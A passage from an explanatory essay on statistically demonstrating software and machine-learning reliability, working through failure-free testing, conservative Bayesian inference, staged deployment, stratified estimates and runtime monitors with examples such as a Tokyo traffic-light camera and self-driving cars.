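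A good development process or a mathematical proof doesn't provide enough evidence either. If a method has produced ten adequate systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance of success next time as (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92%. That leaves about an 8% chance that the next system will be inadequate, far more than one in a billion. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the world. Better statistics can't make up for this lack of evidence. Designers can respond by demanding less of the software, as British nuclear guidelines did when they ruled out assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

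### Replies

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their flight target takes 1.3 years instead of a million. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standards may miss a chance to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but states that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

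How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the common reading that their work 20 years earlier had set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. Cheap computing now allows far longer simulated tests, so the main doubts become whether the test equipment reproduces real use faithfully and whether the results are judged correctly. For a language model with a limit of one serious failure in ten million messages, generating 30 million test answers is mainly a question of computing cost, but every answer also has to be judged correctly.

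Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Others cite the 1993 arguments to defend certifying systems on good practice alone, without a probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini answer that any dispute over which practices are better is about which would lead to fewer accidents, so it needs probabilities too. This seems right. An authority can still use a figure that testing cannot establish to see how much it is taking on trust.

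Scheduled civil air transport is remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) acknowledges. Its record shows that designers can achieve very low failure rates. This doesn't contradict the 1993 papers, which deny that anyone could have known this from tests before the aircraft entered service.

Earlier evidence can also change how much testing is needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculate that a strong prior belief in a car's safety would cut the required 275 million miles to 69 million, while a weak one would raise them to 476 million.

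Dividing the car's limit among its components, as in the Tokyo example, makes each part easier to test. But the division depends on the camera and its safeguards rarely failing together, the same kind of assumption that undermined voting among programs.

### What the runs have to be like

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who has logged 10⁸ failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to claim SIL 3, which requires 3 × 10⁷ such hours. They say this argument generally doesn't work, because the formula holds only under conditions that such records rarely meet. The effect of each condition is easiest to see in the camera team's 120,000 clean approaches.

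The tests must follow the operational profile, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs be identical, not just similar. Some programs stop doing their safety job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. A supplier's records of normal use will not include that combination, but a new customer's data might. For the camera, suppose all the tests took place without snow, but snow affects one approach in 1,000 in real use. If the camera misreads one red light in 50 in snow, the upper limit on its overall failure rate rises from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 22,000. A sample with the true proportion of snow would have included about 120 snowy approaches and had a 91% chance of exposing the weakness.

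A hidden condition can be harder to notice when it is the same in every test. In another example from Ladkin and Littlewood, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

The runs must also be independent. If the 120,000 approaches are 120 visits to each of 1,000 junctions, and the result at a junction never varies, the team has only 1,000 separate results, and the limit is 1 in 333. Real visits differ in light and traffic, so the correct limit lies between that figure and the one for 120,000 independent runs. Runs are also dependent if the software carries information from one approach to the next, because an early error may cause a later one. Testers then need to reset the software between runs or treat a whole trip as a single run.

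The software must stay the same throughout the test. If the team installs an update halfway through, the new version has only 60,000 clean approaches of its own, which support a limit of 1 in 20,000. Correcting the software after a failure raises the same problem, because the correction may introduce a new fault, which the team can rule out only by running the corrected version for a long time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate could still serve as a first approximation, because a simple safety subsystem without machine learning may keep the overall rate low and steady while the learned parts change. The team would have to show this for its particular car, because an update also changes which errors the subsystem has to catch.

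Finally, someone or something must correctly judge whether each run failed. Suppose the judge misses a third of misreadings at random. The chance of seeing no failure is then (1 − 2p/3)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (2n/3) = 4.5 ÷ n

The 120,000 approaches now show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 27,000, and the team needs 180,000 to reach its target. Misses do more damage when they follow a pattern. If the judge is another network that also misclassifies snow-capped lamps as green, it will pass every such error, and more testing with that judge won't reveal them. Rechecking only the runs marked as failures can make the undercount worse, because it removes false alarms without adding the failures the judge missed.

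### Why a coverage test set does not give a failure rate

A test set built for coverage deliberately breaks the first of these conditions by including rare situations far more often than they occur in real use. Suppose the camera team tests 300 red-light approaches in each of six kinds of weather and finds six misreadings, all in snow. The failure rate in the test set is 6 in 1,800, or 1 in 300. If one approach in 1,000 in real use is in snow, and the failure rate in snow is 2%, snow would contribute one misreading in 50,000 approaches. The test-set rate is more than 160 times as high.

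An unrepresentative mix of tests can also make the limit on the failure rate too low. If all 1,800 tests succeed, applying the rule of three to the total gives a limit of 1 in 600. But the 300 sunny approaches among them are compatible with a 1% failure rate in sunshine, and if 60% of real approaches are sunny, those failures alone would amount to 1 in 167 approaches overall. Reweighting the results by situation corrects the proportions, but it can't make up for having so few tests of the most common condition.

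It also can't correct for how people chose the tests within each situation. A tester who picks clear, typical photographs of snow will get a lower failure rate than one who looks for the worst ones, and neither has a random sample of snowy approaches. If developers then keep adjusting the camera until it passes the whole set, a perfect score shows only that the camera passes those tests. To claim a failure rate, the team needs a separate random sample from real use, which the developers do not see until the software is final.

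## Can earlier evidence reduce the testing needed?

The rule of three uses only test results. A team usually knows more about its system, for instance from simulations, design checks or the record of similar systems. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a probability and revise it as test results come in.

### Updating a belief about a failure rate

Suppose the Tokyo camera is either good, misreading one red light in 400,000, or bad, misreading one in 20,000. The team thinks the two are equally likely. A good camera has about a 90% chance of reading 40,000 red lights without an error, and a bad one has about a 14% chance. If the camera reads all 40,000 correctly, the probability that it is good is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.14), or about 87%.

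In practice the rate could have any value, so the assessor needs a prior distribution, which gives each possible rate *x* a weight f(x) before the test. After *k* failures in *n* independent runs, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(rate ≤ p | k failures in n runs) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(x) dx ÷ ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(x) dx

The numerator sums over the rates that meet the limit *p*, weighting each by how well it explains the results, and the denominator does the same for all rates. Unlike a classical confidence level, the ratio is the probability that the rate is below the limit.

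The hard part is justifying f(x). Two common choices are the uniform prior, which gives every rate the same weight, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. With the uniform prior, the camera needs about 120,000 clean approaches to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit of one in 40,000, the same as under the rule of three. With the Jeffreys prior it needs only about 77,000. Both priors imply that the camera is as likely as not to misread more than half of all red lights, which nobody on the team believes. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are hundreds of failures, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the conclusion depends heavily on it when there are few or none.

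### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who can't justify a full prior distribution for the failure rate may still be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) finds which of them leads to the lowest confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

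In the simplest case, the assessor believes with probability *t* that the system's failure rate is at most *e*, and wants to claim that it is at most some higher value *p*. The system then completes *n* runs without a failure. If its failure rate is *x*, the chance of this is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as *x* rises.

The worst prior has to place probability *t* somewhere between 0 and *e*. All of these rates support the claim, so a pessimist puts the whole of *t* at *e*, where a clean record is least likely. The remaining 1 − t lies above *e*. Any of it between *e* and *p* would also support the claim, so the pessimist puts it all just above *p*, where a system that breaks the limit has its best chance of a clean record. This leaves two possible rates, as with the good and bad cameras, and Bayes' theorem gives:

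confidence = t(1 − e)ⁿ ÷ [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for the number of runs needed to reach confidence *c*:

n = ln[c(1 − t) ÷ ((1 − c)t)] ÷ ln[(1 − e) ÷ (1 − p)]

With *t* = 0.9, *e* = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.001, reaching 99% confidence takes about 2,660 clean runs, compared with about 4,600 without the prior belief. If the Tokyo team could justify 90% belief in a rate of one in 400,000, it would need about 33,000 clean approaches instead of 120,000.

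A weak belief makes the test longer. When *e* is far below *p* and *t* is less than about a half, CBI at 95% requires more runs than the rule of three. CBI also can't support a claim that the failure rate is below *e*, however long the test, because the worst prior contains no rate below *e*.

An assessor can't use the same worst-case prior for every question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit is different from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic.

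### What happens after a death

The earlier reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes from this formula. Zhao and colleagues assumed a 90% prior probability that the car causes at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate, and required 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human rate. With the same goal but a prior probability of only 10%, the formula gives the 476 million miles.

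Those figures are for driving without a death. When deaths occur, the worst prior also depends on a floor, the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect. The table shows how many miles are needed for 95% confidence when deaths occur.

| Method | 43 deaths; rate at most 8.72 per billion miles | 1 death; rate at most 4.12 per billion miles |
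|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 4.97 billion miles | 0.24 billion miles |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 0.95 billion |
| CBI with 90% prior belief | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

With 43 deaths, CBI requires 12 to 16 times as many miles as the other methods. The comparison with the classical test is slightly unfair, because that test's mileage is only enough to show that the car's death rate is below the human rate of 10.9 per billion miles.

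The large figure comes mainly from the floor. After a death, a pessimist moves the 90% from the goal down to 10⁻¹⁵, where deaths would be almost impossible, so that a safe car explains the record as badly as it can. In both cases in the table, the requirement is then approximately:

n ≈ {k × ln(p ÷ floor) + ln[c(1 − t) ÷ ((1 − c)t)]} ÷ p

For 43 deaths this gives 78.9 billion miles, and raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would cut it to about 45 billion. The result therefore depends strongly on a number nobody can measure. Burst tyres alone probably cause deaths far more often than the assumed floor of one per quadrillion miles. By the same formula, a car that had completed its 69 million miles and then killed someone would need about 1.5 billion more miles without another death to support the original claim again.

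### Doubts about independence

The formulas above assume independent runs. The model in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the chance of a failure to be different just after another failure. The assessor gives some prior probability to positive correlation, in which failures cluster.

Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the limit on the failure rate. In one example, the assessor has some confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are certainly independent, the 99% limit on the failure rate is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% prior probability to positive correlation between the tests, the limit rises to 0.1.

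The worst case is a system that fails 10% of the time, but in streaks so long that every run in a test has the same outcome. It has a 90% chance of a clean record, however long the test is. A system that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure and a 0.005% chance of completing a million. Beyond a certain point, more clean runs make it more likely that the system is the first kind, which lowers the assessor's confidence.

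Salako and Zhao found two exceptions. If the system may have no faults at all, as with some simple nuclear protection systems, long runs without failure still increase confidence in it. A few failures can also help, because a mixture of passes and failures rules out a perfect streak. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after far more testing.

Such streaks are hard to believe for a camera that has passed thousands of different junctions in changing weather. A more plausible cause is a fault in the test, such as a case generator that produces only easy inputs or a judge that misses every failure. A team can check the judge by including recordings on which the camera is known to fail. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to get strong evidence of this sort before a long test campaign, since the campaign can't provide it.

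### Records that leave out the type of failure

CBI guarantees the most cautious answer only for the data it is given. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when the records count failures but don't distinguish their types.

The example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car. Each time the car plans a movement, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a false negative). Before the monitor enters service, the assessor is 90% confident that its total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, but the required confidence is 95%.

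The missing detail makes no difference as long as there are no failures. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions, and calculate how many more clean decisions would restore the lost confidence. An assessor who doesn't know the type of the failure calculates that roughly 10¹⁰ more are needed. One who knows the type, and also believes that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, needs about 10¹³. If 100,000 cars each made ten such decisions a second, the first number would take about three hours and the second about four months.

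If the assessor can justify a floor only for the monitor's total failure probability, no amount of further operation restores confidence after a failure. A good monitor might then never make one of the two types of error, false positives or false negatives. If the failure was a false negative, a pessimist can hold that a good monitor would make only false positives, so the one in the car must be bad. If the record omits the type of error, the calculation can't account for this possibility and gives a dangerously optimistic result, even though its method is conservative.

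When records don't show the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible split between false positives and false negatives, then use the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. Better records are preferable, but sorting failures by type takes work. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it. The study assumes that they always get this right. Its probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has yet linked them to crashes per mile.

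### Staged deployment

Companies often begin with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the circular problem behind this practice. Only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests a solution for aircraft. Test flights can't show that a type will be safe over hundreds of millions of flights, but regulators initially need confidence only in a small fleet's first six months of operation. Those six months then count as evidence for the next six.

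Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far each stage can go. Their assessor gives a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all and says nothing else about the failure rate. CBI then gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of future use for which the chance of no mishap stays above a chosen level. The horizon is a multiple of the past use without mishaps. For 95% confidence:

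| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Future use supported, as a multiple of past use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

With 92% prior belief, two clean months of a fixed fleet support another ten, or five times as long. A growing fleet uses up this supported period, or horizon, faster. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, a clean period supports only √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, times its own length. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years, then a factory adds ten a month. The horizon drops to 10 months when production starts. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon drops only to 15.4 months.

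In this model, a single mishap destroys all confidence, because it disproves the hypothesis that the system is faultless. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for vehicles with simple tasks in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine. They consider it suitable for cars on public roads only during the early period of use.

In *SCSC Talk* (2022), a post on his blog, Koopman rejects this kind of argument for public roads. He argues that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer believes the system is "probably perfect". He sees the same problem in releasing updates gradually, and proposes building the safety case in stages instead.

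His objection has some force. Five cars that each drive 10,000 km a month cover 600,000 km in a year. A 5% chance of a fatal crash over that distance is about 12 times the American rate for human drivers. Matching the human rate would take about 99.6% confidence that no fatal crash will occur. Even to support 99% confidence over five times the past use, Bishop and colleagues' method needs a 98% prior belief. The method does make the size of the risk explicit, which an informal staged release doesn't, but nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the clean driving.

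### A new version or a new city

Tests of one version are evidence about the next version only to the extent that the next is no worse. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates of the old and new versions as separate unknowns and let the assessor state a probability that the new rate is no higher. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no miles of its own to support the same claim. At 99% confidence that it is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed without earlier evidence.

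The task is harder despite the extra evidence because the assessor began with 90% belief that the old version met its engineering goal, but has stated no such belief about the new one, only that it is probably no worse. An assessor who can independently justify the 90% for the new version should include it.

Past a certain point, more failure-free miles in the old version also increase the testing required of the new one. They strengthen the case that the old version is extremely safe, but a pessimist can explain them by supposing that the old version is much safer than the new one.

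*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the usual practice of either counting all earlier evidence or discarding it. Its example is an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. The claim to be supported is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises confidence in that claim from 84.4% to about 89.9%. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would raise it by the same amount, and each further winter scenario adds less.

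The 90% is based on an estimate that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, but there is no formula for getting 90% from those two percentages. A car that handles rain well but not glare might also do worse in summer. The example assumes the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### Where can the prior belief come from?

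The value of all these methods depends on whether anyone can justify the starting belief. Evidence for it can come from the kind of simple safety subsystem mentioned earlier, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, as Zhao and colleagues point out. It can also come from experience. If most systems that passed similar checks later proved free of serious faults, the share that did is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next one is too. Salako and Muhammad add formal interviews with experts, which American nuclear safety studies have used where data were lacking.

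Each of these is weaker for a learned system on public roads. Braking for a fixed obstacle is a simple function, but Bishop and colleagues note that danger in traffic can be too complex for a simple monitor to detect or resolve. The monitor's effectiveness also depends on which errors the particular car makes, so its record in one car doesn't establish how well it will work in another. Careful development doesn't guarantee reliability either, as the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Formal interviews show how the experts reached their number, but they can't make up for experience the experts lack.

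In the road-testing example, the main obstacle is getting enough experience to justify 90% belief that the car meets its goal. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier calculation gives about 92% belief that a system will succeed after ten out of ten comparable systems have, so ten similar cars known to meet the goal would be enough. But showing that one car causes at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile takes about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Nobody has that record for ten cars, so the reduction to 69 million miles shows only how much 90% belief would help if someone had grounds for it. CBI is more convincing where the target is modest. For an industrial vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000, the same 90% belief cuts the required test from about 3,000 failure-free miles to about 830, and a company could gather the supporting records from earlier vehicles.

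After a system is retrained, a belief that was once justified may no longer hold. Salako and Muhammad say that assessors should apply their results only between significant updates, unless the model is extended to allow for change. Bishop and colleagues say the old record can still count if a developer can convincingly show that an update doesn't reduce safety. But they warn that attempts to repair a learned system may only make its failure rate fluctuate, with no lasting improvement.

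Earlier evidence can therefore still count after retraining, but the two-version calculation shows that how much it counts depends heavily on assurance that nothing got worse. Testing the new version of the Tokyo camera on every recorded approach would provide part of that assurance. It would not reveal new errors on kinds of approach missing from the records, and the team would have to repeat the test after every update.

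## How are situation frequencies and failure rates combined into one figure?

Tests give a failure rate for each situation, but an acceptance criterion applies to all use together. To get a single figure, a team weights each rate by how often its situation occurs and adds the results, as in the sum for the Tokyo camera. Statisticians call the result a stratified estimate and each situation a stratum.

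### Snow in the Tokyo estimate

Suppose snow falls in Tokyo on 1.5 days a year and traffic is the same every day, so 1.5 ÷ 365 = 0.41% of approaches are in snow. The camera misreads 2% of red lights in snow and 0.01% in other weather. Its overall failure rate is:

0.0041 × 2% + 0.9959 × 0.01% = 0.0082% + 0.0100% = 0.018%

Snow causes 45% of the misreadings. A test set in which half the images show snow would have an error rate of about 1%, which is about 55 times the actual rate in Tokyo.

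An error in the frequency of snow changes the total roughly in proportion to snow's share of the failures. If it snows on three days a year, twice the assumed number, the overall rate rises by 45%, to 0.026%. It is therefore most important to check the frequencies of the situations that cause the most failures, even if those situations are rare.

The assumptions used to convert snowy days into snowy approaches can affect the overall failure rate more than the weather record itself. For the same record, if snow lasts four hours each time and half the drivers stay at home, only 0.034% of approaches are in snow and the overall rate is 0.011%. If snow instead stays on the lamps for two days after each snowy day, 1.2% of approaches are affected and the rate is 0.035%.

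The weights also determine how best to divide the tests. If *w* is a situation's share of use, *p* its failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests in it, the standard error of the total is:

√(Σ w² × p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a fixed number of tests, the combined estimate is most precise when each *n* is proportional to w × √(p(1 − p)). The Tokyo team should therefore run about 5.5% of its tests in snow, 13 times snow's natural share. This split needs 39% fewer tests than a test set in true proportion to reach the same precision. A half-snow test set needs about 9% more tests than one in true proportion, because it has too few images from the weather that makes up 99.6% of use. The team needs a small pilot test to estimate the failure rates roughly before it chooses the split.

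### Where the frequencies come from

Weather records are often the best source, but even 30 years of them contain few examples of a rare condition. If a station recorded 45 snowy days in that time, a 95% interval for the long-run average is about 1.1 to 2.0 days a year, which puts the camera's failure rate between 0.016% and 0.021%. The interval should be wider if snowy days come in clusters, and it is misleading if the climate has changed. The long-run average also doesn't predict how many snowy days a particular year will have. If snowy days are independent and average 1.5 a year, about 22% of years have none and 7% have four or more. In a year with four, the camera's failure rate would be 0.032%.

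Traffic counts help convert a number of days into a number of approaches because they record how many vehicles use each road at each hour. But they cover all vehicles, and an automated taxi may drive on different streets and at different hours from the average car.

Logs from a company's own fleet avoid that mismatch, but the first customers may live in sunnier places than later customers. The logs also depend on what the car's sensors detect. Suppose a snow sensor detects 90% of snowy approaches and wrongly reports snow on 1% of the others. The log would show snow on 1.4% of approaches instead of the true 0.41%, and the estimated failure rate would double to 0.037%. For rare conditions, someone has to check a sample of the log entries by hand.

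Where there are no records, experts have to estimate how often a situation occurs. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, consider a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. They need the probability that a car will use it outside those conditions, for instance after crossing into France or once Germany redesigns its signs. Their illustrative value, based on fleet data and past changes to signs, is 0.05%, and it rises over time. They say that statistics alone usually can't supply this probability, and that experts' estimates should be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. At their level of 99.99%, experts could be too optimistic in at most one such judgement in 10,000, and nobody has a track record long enough to check that.

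When inputs vary continuously, a team can estimate their distribution from data. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth hump around each recorded input and adds up the humps, so the total is high where records are dense. The estimate depends on the humps' width and is least reliable where records are sparse, which is where rare conditions lie. Developers often deliberately balance their training data, so its density does not match the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest reweighting such data using records from similar products and expert knowledge, then updating the estimate in operation. Collecting the inputs is fairly easy because they need no labels.

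### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong and colleagues' model estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input from real use. It uses density estimation and extends the idea of strata to very small regions of the input space. The model is a fuller version of one that Zhao and colleagues published earlier.

They explain it with a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and the two classes could stand for red and green lights. The calculation has four steps:

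1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. In the example, the distance between points with different labels suggests a limit of 0.004013, so the cells have sides of 0.004 and there are 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell, by multiplying the estimated density at its centre by its area.
3. Estimate the chance of misclassification in each cell, by generating random inputs there and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. Recorded points in the cell supply the correct label. If a cell has no recorded points, the classifier's own majority vote does. If recorded points in one cell have different labels, the model assumes that the classifier always fails there.
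4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

If *q* is a cell's probability and λ its misclassification rate, the total is Σ qλ. Its variance, which gives a confidence limit, is:

Σ [λ² × Var(q) + q² × Var(λ) + Var(q) × Var(λ)]

This formula treats all the estimates as independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. They applied the model to the Siemens example and two other artificial datasets:

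| Dataset | Cells | Error rate on test points | Estimated misclassification rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, the misclassification rate would be only 0.30% if every cell were equally likely. The estimate is higher because errors occur mostly near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

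The difference between the last two columns is more troubling. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the classifiers' robustness, since small changes to an input rarely change the output. But if the test points follow the operational profile, as the model's data are assumed to, both columns estimate the same quantity and should be similar. The empty cells are a likely cause. When a classifier gets a whole empty cell wrong, its vote gives the cell the wrong label, so the cell is counted as almost free of errors. This would also explain why the gap is largest for sparse data. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption in regions where the classifier does very badly, and suggest having people label more inputs there.

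The published confidence limit for the Siemens example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. It matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give a limit of about 0.9%. Either the published limit is wrong or the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations.

### What happens with real images

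At 0.04 seconds per cell, the Siemens example takes about 42 minutes. The full calculation is impossible for camera images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and even dividing the range of each in half would produce more than 10^59,000 cells.

Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the density in that smaller space. They then test only a random sample of cells around existing images and take a weighted average of the results. This took 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. At the CIFAR-10 speed, 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours.

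The shortcut is much less thorough than the original model. Its confidence limit accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of cells, and assumes that errors in the density and in each cell's misclassification rate are negligible. Because every sampled cell lies around an existing image, the result provides little information about kinds of situation missing from the data. A team would still have to add the missing mass, which is the total probability of those situations.

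In one of two robot case studies, an underwater vehicle in a simulated tank had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network more robust, lowered its estimated misclassification rate. The other study used a real ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, and the same training reduced its average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. A team that measured only robustness could have mistaken this change for an improvement, but Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss of precision can make the system less reliable overall.

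### Failures that the system catches

Many systems include a monitor that flags doubtful outputs during operation, so that the car can slow down or rely on another sensor. Kläs and colleagues include this in the calculation for their stop-sign component. Its target, at 99.99% confidence, is to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. They use the bound:

P(failure without a warning) ≤ F × (1 − O − D) + O

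*F* is the upper limit on the failure rate estimated from testing, *O* is the probability of use outside the intended conditions, and *D* is the lower limit, at the chosen confidence, on the share of failures that the monitor detects. The bound counts all use outside the intended conditions as failure. Strictly, the bracket should be (1 − O) × (1 − D), but the difference is negligible here.

In the example, the component misses about 200 signs in 100,000 test images, and the monitor detects 85 of these failures, or 42.5%. Because this estimate is based on only 200 failures, the share of failures the monitor is guaranteed to detect, at 99.99% confidence, is about 30%. The table shows how each further piece of evidence changes the highest value of *F* that still meets the target.

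| Evidence included | Highest *F* allowed |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| The monitor detects at least 30% of failures | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of the use outside those conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

The 49.5% comes from assuming that half of such use is outside Germany and that GPS detects 99% of it. Kläs and colleagues also make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a failure. This assumption cancels the entire benefit of the monitor and the GPS check, so correcting labels may be a better use of effort than improving the monitor.

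The component in the example would not pass. With 200 failures in 100,000 images, *F* is about 0.26% at 99.99% confidence, above even the most lenient limit in the table.

Kläs and colleagues also give the combined result a confidence of 99.99%, but they don't derive that figure. The limits on *F* and *D* each have up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2 in 10,000, so the guaranteed confidence is 99.98%. To keep 99.99% overall, each limit needs 99.995%, which lowers the guaranteed detection share only slightly. At the more common level of 95%, the loss of confidence is much greater, since ten limits together guarantee only 50%. This is a worst case, because errors in different limits can partly cancel out. The experts' estimate of *O* can't be included in this calculation, because it has no measured error rate.

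The detection share also depends on the mix of failures. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of the Tokyo camera's misreadings in ordinary weather but only 20% in snow. On a half-snow test set it would catch 20% of all failures, because nearly all of them occur in snow. In real use it would catch 42%. Each situation therefore needs its own estimate of the detection share, as it does of the failure rate. The bound also has no term for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every image would have a perfect detection share even though it would make the car unusable.

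A monitor can also take current conditions into account. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for automated valet parking with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. The network combines observations such as rain, fog and speed with the obstacle detector's own uncertainty to give a running estimate of confidence. Experts set the initial probabilities, which data from operation can later refine. Until then, the accuracy of the confidence estimate depends on the experts' judgment.

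### From a missed image to a missed sign

An error in a single image rarely causes harm. If a car misses an obstacle in one image and finds it in the next, it can brake slightly harder. A long run of misses leaves it too little distance to stop. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) recommends examining how errors are distributed as well as how many there are, because later processing can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones.

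Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, starting with a limit for the whole system and deriving one for single images. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The analysis allows this part of the system to miss signs at a rate of 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so the analysis halves this rate to get a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

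The camera system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if it fails on 7 or more. If the images were independent and each had a probability *p* of a miss, the probability of missing the sign would be:

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, with the sum over *i* from 7 to 12

This meets the system's limit of one missed sign in 5,000 for *p* up to about 12.4%. Pai requires the network to miss at most 10% of images, which would give about 0.5 missed signs in 10,000.

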